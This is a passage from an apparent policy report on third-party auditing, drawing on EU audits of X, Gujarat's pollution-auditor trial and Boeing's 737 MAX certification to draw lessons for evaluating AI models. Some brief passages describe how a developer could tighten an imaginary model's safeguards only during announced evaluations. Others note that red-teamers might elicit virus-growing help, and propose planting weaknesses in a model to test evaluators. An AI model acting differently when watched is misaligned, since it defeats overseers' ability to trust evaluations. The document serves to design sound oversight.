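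The second duty is to keep a searchable archive of advertisements so that outsiders can look for scams or political manipulation. Researchers must also be able to query it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. FTI tried the API and got an error message saying that its account had no access. FTI still graded X "positive with comments". The Commission considered that the failed test alone indicated a breach. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed in July 2024.

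The Commission also tested the archive itself. X's system took 200 seconds to produce a report, which X attributed to its technical architecture. Commission staff found a way around the delay and got reports in 15 seconds without errors, so they rejected X's explanation.

Outside research gave the Commission further evidence. A French researcher took 250 advertisements at random from those shown to a group of X users in France and found only 58 per cent of them in the archive. In a second sample, of more than 11,000 advertisements, about 52 per cent were in the archive.

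FTI and the Commission disagreed partly about what the law requires. X's tool could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. FTI considered the tool lawful and recommended adding searches across several countries as an improvement. The Commission decided that the law already required broader searches. An auditor that accepts its client's interpretation of a vague duty can carry out every test properly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A regulator can correct this only if it interprets the law itself.

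FTI found that X fully complied with the third duty, giving researchers access to data. But the Commission found that X interpreted the eligibility rules for researchers too narrowly, gave those it accepted too little data, and banned them from collecting public posts with their own software.

X cited its audit grade to defend its advertising archive. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". It fined X €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems.

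The audit was still useful to the Commission, which cited FTI's failed API test and its remark that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user". FTI's detailed notes supported the case against X, although its grade did not. A regulator that received only the grades, or a redacted summary, would not have seen those details.

### Auditors that decline to judge

FTI was tougher on wider risks, such as threats to elections and public health, and gave X negative grades for how it assessed and reduced them. X refused to carry out the recommendations, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO.

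BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including all those in the table. It said it had not seen enough of the Commission's evidence or the criteria behind the investigation to design proper tests. Its overall opinion was therefore negative, but would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round, four other platforms received no opinion on their handling of wider risks because of such investigations. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

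The auditors' worry is understandable, since the Commission later contradicted FTI on two of the three duties. But FTI showed that an auditor can test a platform against the law without seeing the Commission's file. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* argues that audits should matter most for the duties under investigation. If auditors stay silent until every appeal is over, a platform could go years without an outside opinion on its most doubtful practices.

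Albert sees X's change of auditor as a possible sign of "audit capture", in which platforms gain control over the people who check them. Of the 19 platforms that had been through both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. He acknowledges that some other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence, so a switch is not suspicious in itself. One case also cannot show whether auditors become lenient when a client can replace them, which researchers have tested with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

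### Better grades in the second round

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert found that most auditors reviewed the duties to assess and reduce risks by checking whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a response, but seldom checked whether the responses worked. Platforms must also assess risks before they launch a feature with a critical impact. Several auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say which past launches should have had an assessment.

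Auditors also disagreed about some simpler duties. Platforms must let users label posts that contain advertising, such as influencers' paid promotions. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and found that all had passed, although their auditors interpreted this duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, is more positive. It reports that positive grades for individual duties rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, while negative grades fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Platforms may well have improved after a first year of criticism, but the figures also seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, since the three grades add up to 100 per cent in each round. If so, X's two negative grades for handling risks would have disappeared from the count when BDO declined to judge those duties,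 even if X had changed nothing.

### Waiting for complaints or investigating

Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly for hiring software because the people it harms seldom know they have been wronged. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, and to suspect bias she would need to know how the tool treated hundreds of other people. Many AI risks are hidden in the same way. A chatbot's users, for example, cannot tell whether its developer skipped a biological safety test. California's register of AI auditors also has this weakness, because the state's power to investigate an auditor depends on someone reporting misconduct.

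If New York officials investigated for themselves, they could start by writing to large employers without a published audit and asking which hiring software they use and how much weight they give it. With an employer's applicant records, an official could recalculate a ratio like the 0.75 in the earlier example within minutes. The work is routine but requires paid staff, and the city's department says it lacks the resources. The European Commission can charge platforms a fee, and New York could fund its own investigations with a small fee on employers that use hiring tools.

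Investigations are slow, however. The Commission took almost two years to reach its decision on X, and it was still investigating how X handled wider risks when it announced the fine. X could also dispute what each duty meant, and the Commission needed technical staff to test X's claims.

The Commission could not do this for every duty at every platform. BDO counted 75 applicable duties for X alone. If the others had a similar number, the 23 platforms in the second round would need more than 1,700 checks a year. Audits can cover that many duties and show officials where to look, provided that auditors record failed tests in detail and someone at the Commission reads more than the grades.

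## The Gujarat experiment on who pays and assigns auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether the fear of losing a client makes auditors lenient. They studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, changing how about half of the plants got their auditors and leaving the old rules in place at the rest. They also measured the same things as the auditors and compared the results.

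### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that did not submit an audit report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, hardly checked the auditors' work.

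A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings.

The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board never acted on the results. In 2010 the court refused and, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), told the board to make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

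### The four changes

The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of the plants were textile factories. The researchers chose at random which plants would follow the new rules:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
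3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the re-checks.

To set the fees, the researchers scored each auditor's reading by subtracting the re-check reading from it and dividing by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. This put all the pollutants on one scale. For example, if an auditor reported 140 units where the re-check found 240, and the standard deviation was 200, the score was −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit,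 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of cheating came from measurements of soot and other particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants under the old rules were within the limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent were over it.

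The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks did not show this cluster. They would have shown it if plants had done just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit to suit them. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention. They reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a figure just below the limit cost less than measuring.

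Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 per cent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers kept the uncapped figure because those plants had long records of violations.

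The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain why those plants improved. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

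### Four changes at once

The trial shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. It had too few plants to test them separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could keep the extra money or pass some back to the client. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the measurements.

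In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the trial. It also did not come simply from firms having more money, because they could have spent that money on their other audits too.

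The experiment offers hints about two of the changes, pay for accuracy and re-checks. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at other plants. But all the auditors under the new rules got the bonus at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges re-checked one of their clients, which suggests that re-checks alone have some effect.

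The trial did not test whether companies would pay into a common pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the companies might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Why extra inspections did little

At the same time, the same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat on inspections by the board's own staff. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that they doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

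The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In the researchers' model, inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Random assignment helped in one experiment because it stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, but it hurt in the other because it stopped officials from using their judgment to find the worst polluters. For AI, a government could therefore assign evaluators at random but let officials decide which companies deserve the closest attention. It would still need some random re-checks so that no evaluator could be sure of avoiding one. Officials also need good information to choose well, and the board's information about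 pollution was poor.

### What became of the reform

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but they had to wait for the High Court's consent and did not start until January 2015. The board's software now picks auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

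Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reported that the 2015 guidelines required re-checks. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the trial, found that officials were still only reading the audit reports and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. No official gave a reason. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have used their influence.

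India's public auditor, the CAG, later examined audit reports from 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records mismatches between the auditors' data and the board's inspections, but does not give their size or identify which readings were wrong. Only six of the 26 reports included a calculation of the site's total pollution, and five of those calculations were incorrect. The board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures, and the public could not see the reports.

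The board had also lost staff. Gujarat abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020. Random assignment needed little staff time once the software was running, but re-checks would have needed people and laboratories every year.

Other states did not copy the scheme. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but made no changes. Under India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025, companies can hire their own auditors or authorities can assign them, and fees are left to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules forbid auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit, apart from the audit itself. They also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's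 *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. A model in which companies pay their auditors can therefore continue alongside the one the trial supported.

### Repeating an AI evaluation

Pollution is unusually easy to re-check. The law sets limits for specific pollutants, and two teams using the same instruments at the same outlet should get similar readings. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a re-check proves little, but the researchers could see a pattern across hundreds of plants with several pollutants at each.

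Some AI tests come close to this. An official can ask the same version of a model the same chemistry questions and compare the scores, or check a company's records to see whether it ran a test it had promised.

Red-teaming is much harder to repeat. Suppose an evaluator reports that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier examples, gave no useful help with growing a virus, and a second team then gets detailed instructions from it. The first team may have been lazy, or the second may have had more time, a cleverer idea or a slightly different version of Heron. Under the Gujarat formula, which ties pay to accuracy, the first team would earn less in every case. To protect their fees, evaluators might all adopt the same method, and their results would agree even if they all missed the same weakness.

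There are also far fewer AI companies than factories. If a government oversees five companies and each has two assessments a year, it may take years to tell a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one.

Kalkar and colleagues recognise that evaluators lack reliable methods for some questions. They would separate these from the questions evaluators can already answer reliably, and add requirements as methods improve. Evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. They also suggest hiding simulated cases among an evaluator's ordinary work. The organisers could, for instance, plant a weakness in a model, so that they know what a good evaluator should find. The model would have to be realistic enough to fool the evaluator, which could be expensive.

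Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. An AI company could similarly tighten Heron's safeguards during an announced evaluation and loosen them afterwards. The colleges visited unannounced. An evaluator could also test Heron without warning by using an ordinary customer account, but only after Heron's release.

### Credit ratings and a fund for evaluators

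Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of the company-pays model failing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to grade the risk of the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on the grades, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

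Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support this account. One found that, within the same agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose.

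The reforms that followed did not end the practice. New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 under which agencies would receive payment up front, and later laws restricted the other services they could sell to clients. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid this in AI. In November 2026 they proposed a fund that would stand between companies and the IVOs that assess them. For Heron, it would work roughly like this:

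1. A law requires Heron's developer to pay a fee in advance. The amount depends on how much evaluation its models are likely to need.
2. IVOs submit a plan for testing Heron and a price. A committee rejects those without the necessary skills or security, considers conflicts of interest, and only then compares prices.
3. If several IVOs qualify, the committee chooses between them by rotation or competition. The developer can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
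4. The fund pays the chosen IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds. The developer and the body that oversees IVOs both receive the full report.
5. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the developer nor the original IVO can veto them.

The fund would also give grants for training and new methods, and pay for public reports and its own administration. An administrator independent of companies and IVOs would run it, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees.

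Similar fees already exist. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that support the government's review of their medicines. US public companies likewise finance the board that oversees their auditors, though they still hire the auditors themselves. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

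The reserve addresses the weakness that appeared in Gujarat, where the government adopted random assignment but not the re-checks. With it, officials would not have to find money for each re-check in an ordinary budget. Kalkar and colleagues do not set its size, which depends on how often the government wants to re-check.

Unlike Gujarat's software, the committee would use its judgement, which makes it easier to match an IVO's skills to the job. But the committee could also favour friends or avoid IVOs whose findings cause trouble. Drawing lots among the qualified bidders would reduce that risk. Two of the people who wrote the proposal may also have an interest in its success, because they organise a testing initiative that might qualify for the grants.

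### Few evaluators and secret data

The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms available in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and only some of them can test for a particular danger. If just two can assess whether Heron helps with viruses, its developer can expect to be assigned each of them about half the time and try to stay on good terms with both.

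A small field also makes it harder to find impartial re-checkers. The engineering colleges that did the re-checks in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they had no reason to favour or harm the auditors. An AI evaluator that re-checks a competitor might be harsh to take its work, or lenient because the competitor may re-check it next year. Government testers could do the re-checks instead, if there were enough of them. The fund's grants could bring in new evaluators, but training them would take time.

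Security requirements shrink the pool of evaluators further. Under the proposal, the oversight body or a trusted contractor would check that IVOs and their staff can protect a company's secrets, but passing this check would not give them government clearance to see classified information about weapons. For a test that uses such information, the fund could choose only among evaluators the government had cleared. An administration that disliked an evaluator could exclude it from these tests by denying it clearance, without changing the fund's rules. The government could avoid this problem by having its own staff run the classified part of a test and assigning the rest to outsiders.

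The need for specialist knowledge is a better argument against assigning auditors purely by lottery than against the fund. Auditors in Gujarat measured much the same pollutants at every plant, but an AI evaluation team that is good at finding security holes may know nothing about viruses. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore approve each IVO only for certain kinds of work and let specialists form teams with one organisation in charge.

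An evaluator also has to learn how a company's systems work, and each new evaluator the fund assigns may have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. An AI evaluator might stay with a company for three years. It would come to know the staff well, but the company could not reward a lenient report by renewing the contract.

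## Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and delegated safety checks

In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft for the government work for the company that built it, whereas Gujarat's auditors were outsiders who depended on the plants for business. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets these employees certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, killing 346 people. Faulty activations of a flight-control system were central to both crashes, and the FAA had left the final approval of that system to Boeing. Because the checkers work for the company, the case is more useful for understanding what expertise a government needs than for deciding how to choose or pay an outside auditor.

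### From appointed individuals to company units

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of its job to qualified private people, and it has done so for more than half a century, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

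Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that these appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

In 2005 the FAA issued a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which was fully running by 2009. Under the programme, the FAA authorises a whole organisation. An experienced company such as Boeing then chooses the members of its own certification unit, with little FAA involvement. These members act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

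The FAA made the change to oversee delegated organisations in a standard way, open the programme to more of them and let them do more tasks. It also wanted its experts to get fewer questions from individual engineers, so Boeing's managers and advisers began to filter what reached the agency. The FAA could then concentrate on new or risky designs and leave familiar ones to the people who knew them best. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

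### How MCAS got through

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air.

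1. **2012:** Boeing gave FAA officials a technical briefing with 482 slides. Only two lines of text mentioned MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports from a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing presented it as a minor change to an existing system that would work only at higher speeds.
2. **2013:** The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older "speed trim" system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A member of Boeing's certification unit approved the plan.
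3. **March 2016:** Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
4. **November 2016:** Boeing now had 79 of 91 tasks. In the course of the project, the FAA had also handed over safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for its own review.
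5. **March 2017:** The FAA certified the plane.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. If a pilot took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move twice as far, and MCAS could then activate again.

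FAA guidance for test flights had encouraged the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies to support it. Boeing had evidence against it from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

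The panel also questioned how Boeing calculated the probability of an MCAS failure. Boeing classed one type of failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-1,000 probability that the plane would be in a particular part of its flying range. With that multiplier, a system that failed once in 10,000 times would pass. The panel thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

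FAA engineers were badly placed to notice either problem. Boeing sent them a summary of its hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents. Boeing also failed to update some of its safety documents when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but its certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not, according to Courthouse News. The panel believed the FAA would probably have secured a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS.

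On 29 October 2018, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA certification engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after this crash. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

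### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Some members of Boeing's certification unit saw the danger. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and the FAA never learned of the concerns. No rule required the unit's members to report them to the FAA.

Boeing's procedures also discouraged unit members from going directly to the FAA. Members had to try to solve a problem inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand one of the agency's approved methods, and then had to summarise the conversation for the unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the members who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

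The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, compared with about 1,500 in Boeing's unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, or one for every 62 people they oversaw, and they also had to do certification work of their own. Some were new to the job.

Unions representing FAA staff had warned about this a month before the agency certified the plane. They objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent and rely more on audits afterwards. They thought such audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that airlines might be flying large numbers of the aircraft by then.

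These are failures of delegation, because information could stay inside Boeing even when everyone followed the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but found that the process did not make Boeing's unit members independent enough.

### What Boeing concealed

Boeing's decision to play down MCAS is a different problem, because a company can mislead outside auditors and government engineers alike if they rely on its documents.

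The clearest case of concealment involves a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House investigation, Boeing discovered that the warning did not work on more than 80 per cent of 737 MAX planes, but kept building planes with the fault and hid it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for over a year. A member of Boeing's certification unit knew about the fault and did not tell the FAA.

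The evidence on MCAS is less one-sided. Boeing gave the FAA some documents that described MCAS as new, and it had no legal duty to share the ten-second simulator result. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the 2013 meeting had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting's notes show that the name was for internal use and that Boeing would describe the system differently to outsiders. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive when it withheld the test result and took MCAS out of the manuals.

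### When FAA managers overruled their experts

In other cases the FAA's specialists had the information they needed, but FAA managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. This happened when the specialists objected to the design of the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and to the lightning protection on another Boeing plane, the 787.

FAA managers were also slow to act after the first crash. FAA staff wrote a report finding that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. The report was still awaiting management review when the second plane crashed, and the FAA then left it unfinished as "overtaken by events", according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Senate Commerce Committee investigators later alleged that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

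In an internal survey of the FAA's certification service, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of invited staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsher on the FAA's leaders than the international panel was. But the panel and the inspector general agreed with many of its findings on thin staffing and poor communication. Hiring more engineers would help with those problems, but not if managers can still overrule the engineers to please a manufacturer.

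### The 2020 reform and the powers returned since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law partly reverses the 2005 change by again requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who join a company's certification unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA cannot delegate its findings until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react, such as Boeing's four-second assumption.

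The law also allows larger fines for pressuring unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, a small sum for a company of its size.

The FAA also took back the final check on individual planes from Boeing's staff, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Each new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, issued after this check, which confirms that the plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The checks would probably not have caught MCAS, because it was part of the approved design, but they might have caught the broken sensor warning, which departed from that design.

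The FAA has since returned some of this power. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The agency said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production. At the start of 2026, the 2020 law still limited what Boeing could approve in a new design.

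Alternating weeks lets the FAA compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff. If FAA inspectors found ten faults per plane in their weeks and Boeing's staff found two in theirs, the agency would have a reason to look at Boeing's checks. Under full delegation, the FAA would have no figures of its own to compare.

The FAA's oversight still has gaps. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021, but the OIG still lists two as open. One is to update the rule that let Boeing certify the 737 MAX as a variant of a plane from 1967. A later OIG audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversees 737 and 787 production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

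### The case for delegation

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate some certification work. In the more than ten years before the review of the 737 MAX, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave the FAA's certification process much of the credit for this record. It did not consider heavy delegation unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stays involved and supervises the work.

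Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house instead of delegating it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would have to hire many of them from the manufacturers, at government pay, and their knowledge of a particular aircraft would go out of date once they left those companies.

The safety record supports delegation in general more strongly than it supports the 2005 ODA programme. Many of the planes that flew safely in the 2010s had designs that the FAA approved under the older rules. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the ODA programme, and regulators grounded both, although the House committee did not blame all their faults on the programme.

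The FAA could keep delegating most safety checks and still avoid a repeat of MCAS. It would need enough experts to review any new system that can take control from the pilots, and to review it again whenever the company makes it more powerful. This would be much less work than checking every part of every aircraft.

### Lessons for embedded AI evaluators

Embedded AI evaluators also work inside the company they check, and they could miss late changes to a model, as the FAA did with MCAS. A duty to report such changes and a direct way to reach government staff who can understand a warning would both help. Boeing's engineers had enough access to see the problem, but their concerns went no further than their colleagues.

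Boeing's conflict of interest applies less closely to AI evaluation. Boeing's checkers depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers, while an embedded evaluator from METR or Accenture has a different employer. That employer may still want to stay on good terms with the AI company.

Boeing's checkers also had the backing of the FAA, which could refuse to certify the plane and had decades of detailed standards to judge it against. Embedded evaluators under the White House accord have no regulator with that kind of power and no comparable standards.

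## How much expertise a government needs to check outside auditors

The FAA had the authority to ground an aircraft, but it had too few engineers in the right office to question what Boeing told it about the 737 MAX. Governments that use outside AI evaluators could have the same problem, because the evaluators know more than the government's own staff, who may be unable to tell good work from bad.

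### Competence and control

A government wants an intermediary that is both capable and easy to direct, but more of one usually means less of the other. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this the governor's dilemma. A capable intermediary knows things the government does not and is hard to replace, so it can resist instructions or quietly follow its own priorities. The government can tighten its control with detailed rules, frequent reports and short contracts, but these measures leave the intermediary less room to use its skills and less reason to develop them.

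Suppose a ministry tells a laboratory to test Heron, the imaginary model from earlier examples, with a fixed list of 500 questions. Officials can easily check that the laboratory asked all of them. But if a tester notices that Heron gives away more in long role-play conversations, she has to ask permission to investigate. If the ministry lets the laboratory decide what to test, the laboratory will probably find more, but officials will have more trouble judging whether it tested thoroughly enough.

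In-house expertise makes this trade-off less severe. Officials who have attacked models themselves can give a laboratory freedom in how it tests and still recognise a lazy effort. A government therefore needs to know whether hiring outsiders makes its own staff more or less skilled.

Some people fear that if a government outsources testing, its staff will forget how to run tests and the best of them will leave for the contractors. Others expect officials to learn from working beside specialists. There is little direct evidence for either view. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, comparing auditing in nine industries. In several, including aviation and health care, public bodies kept their access to companies' information and learned from it. These bodies wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work.

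This supports learning through access more than through outsourcing, because the public bodies were involved first and handed over work later. Stein and colleagues also warn that private organisations may keep what they learn to themselves, as oil companies did with their climate research. They did not measure officials' skills before and after a handover, so the question remains open. The terms of the contract probably matter a good deal, because an official would learn very little from Heron's final score alone but could run the next test herself if she sat in on the tests and read the transcripts.

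### What nine industries suggest

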